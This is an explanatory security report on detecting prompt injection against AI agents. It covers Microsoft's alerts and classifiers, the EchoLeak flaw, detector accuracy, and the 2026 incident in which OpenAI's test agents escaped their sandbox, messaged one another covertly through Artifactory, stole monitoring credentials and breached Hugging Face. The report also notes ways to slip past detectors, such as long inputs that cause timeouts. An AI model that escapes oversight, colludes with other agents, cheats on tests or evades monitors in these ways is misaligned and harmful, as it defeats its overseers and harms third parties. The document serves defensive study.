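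AISI's incident is a small example of a behaviour rule that worked on something unforeseen. AISI's testers hadn't expected an agent to invent people and pressure a maintainer, but the organisation's general security monitoring raised an alert when the agent sent data out over Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The detection was partly luck, since the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub and might otherwise have raised no alert. The activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI says that monitoring built for the test could have caught it sooner. It is now adding some.

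### Testing again after each change

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the agent's instructions, its tools or permissions, or the software that produces and converts its telemetry. Each repeat should check whether the attack still works and whether the rule still fires when the agent misbehaves.

A better model can make the detection rule hard to test. If the model ignores all 50 emails, no trace contains the behaviour that the rule should detect. Running the rule on saved traces only partly helps, because those traces have the old field names. The company can instead use a test copy of the agent and replace its model with a short script that always looks up the dummy customer and emails the record to the tester. The tools, the telemetry and the SIEM then handle a real lookup and a real email, even if the new model would have ignored the attack.

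| Old attacks on the new version | Scripted misbehaviour | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Raises an alert | Keep the rule and continue repairing the agent |
| Work | Raises no alert | Repair the rule or the logging at once |
| Fail | Raises an alert | Keep the rule and write new attacks for the new model |
| Fail | Raises no alert | Repair the detection, even though the agent looks safe |

The last row is the easiest to overlook, because a company that only replayed its old emails would see no successful attacks and no alerts, and might take both as good news. The Gemini results suggest that an attacker who wrote a new email could still succeed, and in the case this row describes, the SOC wouldn't notice.

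The scripted test costs almost nothing and can run every night. Writing new attacks takes skilled people or a lot of computing, so the company might do that only when it changes the model or adds a tool.

### Can AI write the rules?

Much of this work is slow, and security companies would like AI agents to do it. The most detailed public test of one step is Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026). *CTI-REALM* gave AI agents published reports about attacks, logs from staged versions of those attacks, and tools to search the logs. The agents had to find the relevant records and write a working detection rule. Of the 50 tasks, 25 concerned Linux machines, 17 concerned AKS, a Microsoft service for running groups of programs, and 8 concerned Microsoft's wider cloud.

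Claude Opus 4.6 did best of 16 model configurations, scoring 0.637 out of 1. The finished rule accounted for 65 per cent of the marks, partly for its accuracy on the logs and partly for its quality as judged by another model. The other 35 per cent were for intermediate steps, such as choosing the right report and the right logs, so the score isn't the share of attacks that the rules caught. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at finding the evidence than at turning it into a rule, earning 76 per cent of the marks for the intermediate steps and 57 per cent for the finished rules.

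Microsoft's *CTI-REALM*, a blog post about the test, later added a score of 0.685 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The post also gives scores by platform of 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on AKS and only 0.282 in the wider cloud, where a rule often has to combine several kinds of log. The support agent's rule is hard to write for the same reason when it has to combine data from the trace, the customer database and the mail server.

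None of the tasks involved traces from an AI agent. The logs also covered only one to three days each, so they were a weak test for false alarms. A rule that fires on 12 of 100,000 ordinary tasks might raise no false alarms in so little traffic. Microsoft calls for human review before anyone uses such rules.

Workflow tips written by people also helped a smaller model in the test, closing about a third of its gap with a larger one. A company that wants an AI system to draft its rules could give it the description of the behaviour and the list of fields from the earlier steps. It could also show the system 25 of the 50 variants and keep the other 25 for testing.

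### Matching a past intrusion to existing rules

Detection rules already exist for some attack behaviour. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, used published accounts of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to match each stage to rules its customers can switch on. It recommends rules for outcomes, such as a data-processing program opening a command shell, a program collecting passwords, or a new program contacting an unusual address. It also advises leaving these rules on for programs a customer trusts, including approved AI agents, which is sensible because an attacker may be controlling one of them.

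The exercise is a useful checklist, but it doesn't measure how well the rules detect attacks. Elastic used public reports and synthetic data for its demonstration, says it doesn't claim complete coverage, and gives no detection rate. A rule that appears to cover a stage of an attack may not fire if the customer's logs lack a field, or may fire so often on ordinary work that analysts ignore it. A customer can check for these problems only by reproducing the behaviour on its own systems and then running the rule on its own traffic.

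Elastic's list would also do little against the planted email, because that attack uses only the support agent's own tools and account, so the company still has to write a rule from its own test.

### Linking attack, detection and repair

With Project Perception, Microsoft is trying to automate the whole sequence. The Next Web's *Microsoft built an agentic security system* (2026) dates the announcement to 27 July and the start of the public preview to 3 August. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) describes "red" agents that simulate attacks, "blue" agents that detect and triage threats, and "green" agents that repair weaknesses. Microsoft claims on its product page that a finding "moves straight to a fix", with the customer setting limits and approving high-impact actions.

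Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* calls this design a different level of coordination from Microsoft's earlier tools. The United Nations University article *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* leaves open whether the evidence matches the ambition. The most useful figures for a buyer would be those from the support agent's example: how many unseen attack variants the resulting rules catch, and how often they fire on ordinary traffic.

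A linked system could save a lot of time, since a finding can otherwise wait weeks between the testers, the SOC and the developers. But if similar models write both the attacks and the rules, they may overlook the same things. The rules would then score well on the system's own tests but miss an attack that a person would have thought of. A customer can check for this by keeping a set of human-written attacks out of the system and testing the rules against them.

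Going straight from a finding to a fix could also leave the SOC without an alert, unless the green agent adds the rule for refused lookups along with the repair.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* raises concerns about permissions, accuracy, oversight and the ability to audit what the agents did. Permissions deserve particular attention because an agent that repairs systems needs the power to change them and may have to read records that contain an attacker's text. The customer should therefore test the repair agents with planted instructions too, and keep logs of their actions that the agents can't alter.

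## Runtime alerts at Microsoft and the EchoLeak flaw

A company that builds its support agent with Microsoft's tools can supplement its own detection rules with alerts that Microsoft maintains for all its customers. The tools include Foundry, a platform for building applications on models such as OpenAI's, and Copilot Studio, which Zenity's researchers used for their replica. The alerts appear in Microsoft Defender, a family of security products with a shared portal where a SOC can work.

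### From an email to an incident

The first check is Prompt Shields, a classifier that scans text for attempts to manipulate a model. Microsoft distinguishes user prompt attacks, which the user types, from document attacks, which a third party hides in an email, file or web page. The planted email is a document attack. Prompt Shields can scan both user input and tool output. The support agent receives the email as the output of `read_email`, so a developer who switched on only the user-input check would leave the planted text unscanned.

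The classifier returns two values, `detected` and `filtered`. The developer decides whether a detection blocks the text or only annotates it. In annotate mode, a detection returns `detected: true` and `filtered: false`, and the text still goes to the model.

Defender for Cloud, the Defender product for cloud services, then receives the result and can raise an alert. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists one alert for a jailbreak attempt that Prompt Shields blocked and another for an attempt that it detected but let through, because of the customer's settings or because the classifier had low confidence. Both have medium severity, although only the second attack reached the model, so a SOC that sorts its queue by severity alone would give them the same priority.

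Both alerts concern direct injection, in which the user is the attacker. As of February 2026, the list had no general alert for instructions in a document. The closest was a high-severity alert for invisible text, which would miss a planted email written in ordinary characters. Prompt Shields could therefore flag the email without Defender raising a matching alert. The company can cover this gap by writing the `detected` value to the agent's trace and adding its own rule in the SIEM.

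An alert can include the suspicious part of the prompt or the model's response if the customer has turned on user prompt evidence, a setting described in Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services*. Appel, who writes a blog about Microsoft's security products, notes that the analyst sees only the flagged segment, not the full prompt history. That may be enough to recognise an attack, but the analyst still needs the trace to find out what the agent did next.

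Defender also groups alerts that seem related into one incident. Microsoft says it correlates signals from all its Defender products and shows the accounts, devices and agents involved as a graph. If the address that sent the planted email had also sent phishing messages to staff, the analyst might see both attacks together. She can also search the agent's activity in the `CloudAppEvents` table, whose event types include `InvokeAgent`, `InferenceCall` and several for tool use. These correspond closely to OpenTelemetry's spans for an agent run, a model call and a tool call.

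The main types of alert differ a lot in how much they would help with the planted email:

| Alert type | Severity | Would the planted email trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempt, blocked or detected | Medium | Probably not, because these alerts are for direct injection |
| Invisible instructions | High | Only if the attacker hid the text this way |
| Attempt to learn the system's instructions or abilities | Low | Possibly, if the attacker explored first |
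| Phishing link in a prompt, tool output or response | High | Only if the email contained a known malicious link |
| Credentials in a model's response | Medium | Only if the stolen records contained some |
| Unusual use of a tool | Low | Possibly, because of the forty lookups |
| Unusual kind of sensitive data in responses (preview) | Medium | Probably not |
| Access from Tor or a known malicious address | High | No, because the agent connects as usual |
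| Very high or repetitive use that runs up costs | Medium | No |

The alert for unusual sensitive data looks for types of information that haven't appeared in the agent's responses before. A support agent gives customers their own addresses and order details every day, so somebody else's address is not a new type. The alert for unusual tool use is the most promising, but it has the lowest severity. The company could raise that severity for an agent with all three abilities of the lethal trifecta.

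### What Microsoft blocks and what the customer must switch on

Defender can also inspect an agent's tool calls as the agent makes them, because an attacker may influence the agent's plan while every step stays "within the agent’s allowed permissions" (Microsoft, 2026). In Copilot Studio, Defender can stop a suspicious call before the tool runs, tell the user, and raise an alert.

For each proposed call, the agent sends the detector the recent conversation, the outputs of earlier tools, the proposed tool and inputs, and its stated reason for the choice. If the detector doesn't answer within one second, the call goes ahead by default. Organizations can choose to block the call instead, which is safer, but then a slow detector interrupts honest customers. If the support agent makes 15,000 tool calls a day and one in a thousand times out, 15 calls a day run unchecked under the default setting.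 That is tolerable if the timeouts are random, but much less so if long inputs cause them, because an attacker could then avoid the check by sending a long email.

According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, Defender still blocks suspicious activity if the customer hasn't connected the Microsoft 365 connector, but no alerts or incidents appear in the portal. An attacker could then try one wording after another without the SOC seeing the blocked attempts.

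| Function | What it does | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields for user prompts | Blocks or annotates | Check that nobody has changed the default |
| Prompt Shields for documents | Blocks or annotates | Check that it is on and covers tool outputs |
| Defender alerts for AI services | Reports | Switch on the AI services plan |
| User prompt evidence | Adds suspicious text to alerts | Switch it on separately |
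| Real-time protection in Copilot Studio | Blocks tool calls and reports them | Set it up with a Power Platform administrator, and connect the Microsoft 365 connector |
| Agent activity in Defender's search | Records | Switch on audit logs and the connector |

It is unclear whether protection against document attacks is on by default. Microsoft's current tables of default policies list protection against user prompt attacks but don't mention document attacks. The 2024 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* listed both as on. Spotlighting, a further protection that re-encodes a document to mark it as less trustworthy, is off by default and makes the input longer. Checking the company's own settings and sending a test email would be more reliable than relying on Microsoft's documentation.

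Settings that worked in June 2026 may also have stopped working in July. From 1 July, Microsoft moved much of its agent security to Agent 365, a separately licensed service. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, confirms that customers now have to license it for comparable features. Microsoft had warned that existing Agent 365 rules set to block would stop blocking on that date until customers redefined them. It had also said that alerts from older real-time protection rules would become entries in a table called `BehaviorInfo`. Analysts can search the table, but its entries don't reach the alert queue unless the customer writes a detection for them.

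The notice is confusing about Copilot Studio. It lists real-time protection among the features that need the new licence, then says that the version in Defender for Cloud Apps remains unchanged for customers who continue to use it. A company that read only the second statement might have done nothing and then taken fewer alerts in July as a good sign.

A Microsoft workshop recommends a routine that would catch this. The security team triggers alerts under controlled conditions, checks the evidence, makes the smallest repair that works and tests again. The company should run this routine after licence changes as well as software changes.

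### What happened with EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In early 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, discovered that an outsider could make Copilot disclose this material by sending an employee an email. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and its public vulnerability number is CVE-2025-32711.

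The email contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with the company's internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer then included a web address containing internal data. The employee's browser requested that address automatically, as it does to load an image, which sent the data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email.

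Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies made it public in June. Microsoft rated it critical and said no customers had been affected.

That statement deserves some weight, because Microsoft runs the service and could search records that no customer holds. But it didn't come with an account of which records Microsoft had searched or how far back they went. It is therefore hard to tell whether Microsoft had checked thoroughly and found nothing or simply had no sign of an attack. A customer who wanted to check for itself would have needed records from several places:

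| Stage | Trace it would leave | Who would probably hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The message, its sender and its delivery record | The customer's email team |
| Copilot retrieves the text | A list of the emails and files used for an answer | Microsoft, and the customer's compliance team if auditing records it |
| Copilot produces the answer | The question, the answer and any classifier result | Microsoft, and the customer's compliance team if it keeps the text |
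| The browser sends the request | The address contacted, the device and the time | The customer's network or device security team |

Each record looks fairly ordinary on its own. The email is one of thousands, and Copilot is supposed to retrieve emails. Copilot's answer is the best evidence, because it contains both the internal data and the outside address. The network log may show much less, since encryption usually hides everything in a web address except the name of the site.

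Joining the records by time would also work badly. The email might arrive on Monday and Copilot might not retrieve it until Thursday, so a rule that looks for a suspicious email and an odd web request within the same hour would find nothing. The analyst needs the message's identifier in the retrieval record so that she can trace a bad answer to the email that caused it and search every other mailbox for copies.

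Microsoft has since given customers more of this evidence. In its announcement, it acknowledged that security teams had lacked visibility of injection attempts against Microsoft 365 Copilot. `CloudAppEvents` now has a `JailbreakDetected` field for attacks by the user and an `XPIADetected` field for planted instructions, with a reference to the file that contained them. XPIA is Microsoft's abbreviation for cross-prompt injection attack.

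These additions would probably not have revealed EchoLeak. The post describes detection of planted instructions only in SharePoint files, and EchoLeak used an email. The ready-made alerts also depend on a risky user, internet address or session, but the person asking the question in EchoLeak was an innocent employee at her usual computer. If, as Aim Labs reported, its email got past Microsoft's injection classifier, a field like `XPIADetected` would have read false, because these fields record the classifier's result.

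### Judging a message, an action, a sequence or a change

The support agent and EchoLeak are both cases of a planted email, but different detectors suit them.

| What the detector judges | Support agent | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Does the email contain instructions for the agent? | Does the email contain instructions for Copilot? |
| One action | Should the agent open this record, or write to this address? | There may be no tool call to check |
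| A sequence of actions | Did the agent open a stranger's record and then email someone outside? | Did Copilot retrieve an outside email and internal data, then put an outside address in the answer? |
| Departure from normal use | Did the agent open far more records than usual? | Did the browser contact an unfamiliar address just after an answer? |

A message detector such as Prompt Shields can act earliest, before the model has read the text. It doesn't depend on what the agent does, so Microsoft can offer the same detector to every customer. Apart from the problem of reworded attacks, its weakness is that harmless emails also contain instructions, such as a customer's request to "please send the details to my new address."

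An action detector can stop an attack just before it does damage, however the attack is worded. Microsoft is extending this to agents on employees' own computers, where Defender can inspect prompts, tool calls and tool responses. For the support agent, the detector also needs to know who sent the email, and Copilot Studio provides some of that context by sending earlier tool outputs with each call. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser displayed the answer, so a check on tools such as `send_email` would have had no call to inspect.

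A sequence detector, such as the rule developed from the tester's email, can connect the steps. But it usually raises an alert only after the last step, and someone has to think of the sequence beforehand.

Detectors of unusual behaviour avoid that last problem, so they are useful against attacks that nobody has imagined. But they first need a period of normal use to learn from. Microsoft warns that its sensitive-data alert won't fire on new resources for a while, even though a newly released agent may have the most configuration mistakes. If an attacker is already stealing data during that period, the detector may learn to treat the theft as normal. It will also tend to miss an attacker who takes one record a day, and to raise false alarms when the company runs a sale.

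### How accurate these detectors are

Microsoft's list of alerts includes no recall or false-positive rates. Outside researchers have measured the accuracy of message detectors, including Microsoft's, more often than they have measured the other kinds of detectors.

*Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett and colleagues, 2025) tested six detection systems, including Prompt Shields, on attacks altered to avoid detection. In some combinations of system and technique, every altered attack got through. Vendors may have updated their products since. Some of the researchers work for Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems.

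*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives broader evidence from attacks on 12 published defences, including detectors. Researchers from several AI companies and universities adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers had more time and skill than a typical criminal, so the 90 per cent figure is closer to a worst case than to a prediction of how often real attacks would succeed.

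False-alarm rates depend just as much on the choice of test. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 339 harmless texts containing words that are common in prompt injections. Existing detectors' accuracy fell to around 60 per cent on these texts, so they wrongly flagged about 40 per cent of them. Ordinary customer email would produce far fewer false alarms. But a company that sells security software might receive many emails like these texts, because its customers write about attacks.

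Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2025) compares PromptGuard 2, which scans individual messages for injections, with AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to read the agent's reasoning and check whether its sequence of actions still serves the user's request. Meta developed both detectors, so the comparison isn't independent. The researchers ran both on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks with planted instructions.

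| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks but also interfered with more legitimate work. It costs more to run because it needs a large model to read each step. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better against both defenses.

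None of these figures is the recall of a SOC, which also depends on its analysts.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose attackers succeed in 10 of a million sessions with an AI system. A detector with 90 per cent recall raises 9 real alerts. If its false-positive rate is 1 per cent, it also raises about 10,000 false ones. Its precision is 0.09 per cent, or one real alert in about 1,100. Reading all the alerts at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. If the detector blocked sessions instead, it would block about 10,000 legitimate sessions to stop nine attacks.

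Requiring a second condition can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a rule about the agent's actions has 80 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and fires independently of the first detector in both attacks and harmless sessions. It would fire on about 7 of the 9 detected attacks and about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms.

| Alert when | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
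|---|---|---|---|
| The first condition is met | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| The second condition is met | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Both are met | 7.2 | 10 | 42% |
| Either is met | 9.8 | 10,990 | 0.09% |

The same result follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a session is an attack start at about 1 to 100,000. Each condition multiplies the odds by the ratio of its recall to its false-positive rate. This ratio is 90 for the first condition and 800 for the second. Together they multiply the odds by 72,000, which gives odds of 0.72 to 1, a probability of 42 per cent.

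The calculation depends mainly on the two conditions being independent in harmless sessions. Consider a customer who writes, "Please look up my mother's order and send the details to my sister." The message detector may flag this request as an injection, and the request also leads the agent to open someone else's record. Suppose 5 per cent of the message detector's false alarms also meet the second condition, instead of 0.1 per cent. There are then 500 false alerts instead of 10, and precision falls from 42 to 1.4 per cent. The second condition's overall false-positive rate could still be 0.1 per cent, so testing each condition separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

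Dependence among the attacks has much less effect when the rule requires both conditions. With recalls of 90 and 80 per cent, the two detectors must both catch between 7 and 8 of the 10 attacks. Dependence matters more if the company raises an alert when either condition is met. Two independent detectors would then catch 9.8 of the 10 attacks on average, but only 9 if the second misses every attack that the first misses.

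Meta's results allow a rough check of whether PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck miss attacks independently. Of the attacks that succeeded with no defence, 43 per cent still succeeded against PromptGuard 2 alone and 16 per cent against AlignmentCheck alone. If the misses were independent, about 7 per cent would still succeed with both in use, which would be 1.2 per cent of all attacks. The measured rate was 1.75 per cent, so the misses may overlap a little, though the difference amounts to only a few attacks.

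Requiring both conditions also lets an attacker escape detection by evading either one. If someone finds wording that cuts the first detector's recall to 10 per cent, the combined rule catches fewer than one attack in ten, even though eight in ten still meet the second condition. The company could therefore send sessions that meet both conditions to an analyst at once and review a sample of those that meet only the second. AI-assisted triage, which Hugging Face used in 2026, could make it practical to review a larger sample, but the triage model will miss some attacks too.

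To find out how often harmless sessions meet both conditions, the company can run the combined rule on its 100,000 saved tasks. If the conditions are independent, it should expect about one false alarm. Twenty false alarms would show that the conditions tend to occur together. Even if there were none, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a million sessions would produce 30 false alarms and precision would be 19 per cent, but the number of alerts would still be manageable.

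## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as two security teams saw it

A precise detector does little good if the people who receive its alerts let the activity continue, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's test agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had looked at related activity three times before the break-in. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own but didn't know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI contacted it on 20 July.

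Most of the public information about OpenAI's side comes from the technical report it published on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside view of what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts from the agents, almost all from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff decided in May, June and early July.

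### What the agents were doing

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The agents worked in isolated environments, without direct internet access and without the filters that block hacking in OpenAI's products. They could install software from Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran on its own network, and many of them shared one login to it.

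OpenAI's tests include 198 tasks that no model has solved, and some are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory and use flaws in it to reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of them apparently hoped to learn how the test was scored.

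The agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's processing servers disclose credentials and, later, run the agents' commands. The agents ran code on 41 of these servers and copied four private code repositories. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem related to the tests.

### Three warnings before the break-in

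| Date | Signal | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team notices unexpected activity | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 27 June | Alert for a port sweep | An evaluation was using Artifactory for messages and as a route into the network | Let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | An alert or an outage | Someone had administrator control of Artifactory | Rebuilt it and resumed work on 7 July |

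The observation in May already showed both things that mattered later, that agents were communicating and that agents were online. OpenAI doesn't say which team made it or whom that team told. The news evidently didn't reach the leaders responsible for incident detection and response, because OpenAI says the message board was still not apparent to them in early July. One plausible reason is that researchers often see models cheat, so they may have taken the messages for another flaw in the training setup. OpenAI calls cheating common in training and says most of it consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. The team may also not have known where to report model behaviour, the problem raised at one of the NIST workshops.

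The delay left a security hole open, and it also meant that the internal research model that later carried out most of the attack was in training while agents had the message board and internet access. OpenAI found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication between agents, which probably made the model more likely to think of using Artifactory this way. Rebuilding Artifactory in July deleted the messages but couldn't reverse the effects of that training.

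The alert on 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which accept traffic. Intruders often begin with a port sweep. The responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

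OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons. They may have treated the alert as a benign positive, since agents in a hacking test are likely to probe a network. But identifying the program behind an alert doesn't show that its activity is harmless. Each task called for an attack on one target, so sweeping the research network was not part of any task. The responders also seem not to have known that the agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, nine days after it happened.

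OpenAI's report gives two accounts of that discovery. In the main text, a monitoring alert started the investigation. In the timeline, responders noticed unusual activity while restoring Artifactory after an outage caused by the agents' heavy use. If the timeline is right, OpenAI found the compromise only because the agents had overloaded a server, and a quieter intruder might have kept its access for longer.

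Responders took Artifactory offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. They then brought up a replacement, blocked the flaw and stopped giving new runs the shared login. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July. These steps were a reasonable repair of a software fault. But the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board, even though on-call staff had identified it on 27 June, so they didn't know that a large group of agents was cooperating to find flaws.

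The replacement worked for less than two days. On 6 July it blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses, but at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents got through to a public website. By that afternoon they were leaving messages again, this time in folder names. OpenAI's timeline lists no other alert until 19 July. A rule that reported any connection from Artifactory to an unapproved address would probably have fired at 00:06, three days before the break-in. OpenAI says it has since added alerts for both successful and failed attempts to get around its network restrictions.

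### A weekend at Hugging Face

At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, one of Hugging Face's servers opened a dataset that an agent had uploaded and returned some of its own settings, including credentials. At 16:07 the agents ran their first command on a server. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access across several groups of servers.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, AI-assisted detection found the intrusion. The company uses a language model to triage its security telemetry, and several signals together revealed the compromise. Wijk and colleagues report that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. The last agent action that the company later recovered occurred at 14:14 that day, almost 58 hours after the first credentials leaked.

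The disclosure omits the time of the first alert and who saw it. But one of the repairs it lists is that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that on the Saturday a page came late or not at all. The system may have rated the signals too low, or it may have rated them correctly but not paged anyone at the weekend. The repair would help only in the second case, because a signal rated too low still won't page anyone.

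Combining signals cuts false alarms, but it may have added to the delay because the alert can't appear until every condition is met. Rules for single events, like those Elastic matched to this intrusion, can fire sooner but with more false alarms. A company could use such rules to page someone about its most sensitive servers and wait for a combination of signals everywhere else.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

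After cutting the agents off, Hugging Face had to find out what they had done. On 27 July it published a long technical timeline, which Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, recommends as a crash course in modern attack methods. It covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

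| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through the server clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

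About two thirds of the actions happened over the weekend. If an analyst spent one minute on each cluster, reading them all would take about 105 hours, or 13 working days. Hugging Face instead had AI agents go through the log to build the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours rather than days.

According to the passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the record of the agent's actions came from its own logs on a code sandbox, which victims rarely get to read. The logs began two days before any credentials leaked, so they covered preparations outside Hugging Face's systems. With only its own telemetry, the company would probably have had a much less complete account.

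Hugging Face first tried to do the analysis with leading models through commercial providers. This required sending large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters, which couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked work as malware analysis and incident response, which are ordinary tasks for a SOC. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

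Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble inside OpenAI. The filters on GPT-5.6 Sol hindered their analysis until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access, which they call crucial for their work. A company responding to an incident, especially on a Sunday, can't count on getting such an exception in time.

Hugging Face ran the model itself, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in it on the company's own systems. The company advises others to have a capable model tested and ready before an incident. It says it isn't arguing against safety filters on hosted models.

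For the company with the support agent, keeping the data in-house may be the better reason, because a trace of the attack contains forty customers' records. The company can also check for refusals in advance by asking a hosted model to reconstruct its 50 test attacks from traces that contain dummy data. If the model refuses, the company has time to set up another model.

An AI reconstruction also needs checking. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and found that one of these agents had missed a large amount of data and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent in the transcripts used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent title, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for its own analysis. Analysts could compare a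 random sample of clusters with the raw log, but they should check the full list of stolen credentials, because any credential that isn't replaced can let the attacker back in.

### How the companies connected their cases

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Hugging Face had described an attack by an autonomous agent system that seemed to be built on security research software, but didn't know which model the system used. OpenAI had found its own security-testing agents in control of Artifactory eleven days earlier, but nobody there seems to have connected the two incidents yet.

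What led OpenAI to the answer was a separate attack on its own network. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, its monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests involving Artifactory's accounts. This activity had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and if it hadn't happened, OpenAI might have learned of its agents' role only from Hugging Face. Much of that day's damage came after the alert:

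| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of the machine underneath Artifactory |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the start of containment. OpenAI doesn't say when someone first read the alert, so it isn't clear how much of this time passed before anyone saw it and how much was spent investigating. The stolen sensor credentials are particularly worrying because an intruder could use such credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

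On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. These matches showed that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made the incident public the next day.

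The companies had been in contact since 17 July. Comparing server and account names then might have revealed the match three days earlier, provided Hugging Face had already found those names in its logs. A company that asks a supplier about a breach could routinely send a list of its own outgoing addresses and server names and ask whether any appear in the evidence. The company would then know whether it was a victim of the breach or the source.

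### OpenAI's new rules for alerts

A monitor, usually another model, can read an agent's written reasoning and tool calls and raise an alert if it finds signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around security. OpenAI had monitored agents this way for some time, but mostly those its own staff used for coding. It has since extended the monitoring to training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every use of a model with tools.

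OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

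The new rule requires responders to have a reason for letting an evaluation continue, whereas on 27 June it continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The two 30-minute periods may run one after the other, so a pause can come an hour after the monitor's finding, in addition to the time the monitor takes to detect anything.

OpenAI is also writing an escalation procedure for misbehaving models. It will define which behaviour staff must report, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may pause work or approve a restart. The earlier signals give some idea of how much difference the new rules might make:

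| Signal | Probable effect of the new rules | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, agents exchanging messages | The team would have to report it | Would a research team recognise it as the kind of coordination the rules mean? |
| 27 June, port sweep | A pause, unless responders could dismiss the alert | Would "an evaluation caused it" count as a false alarm? |
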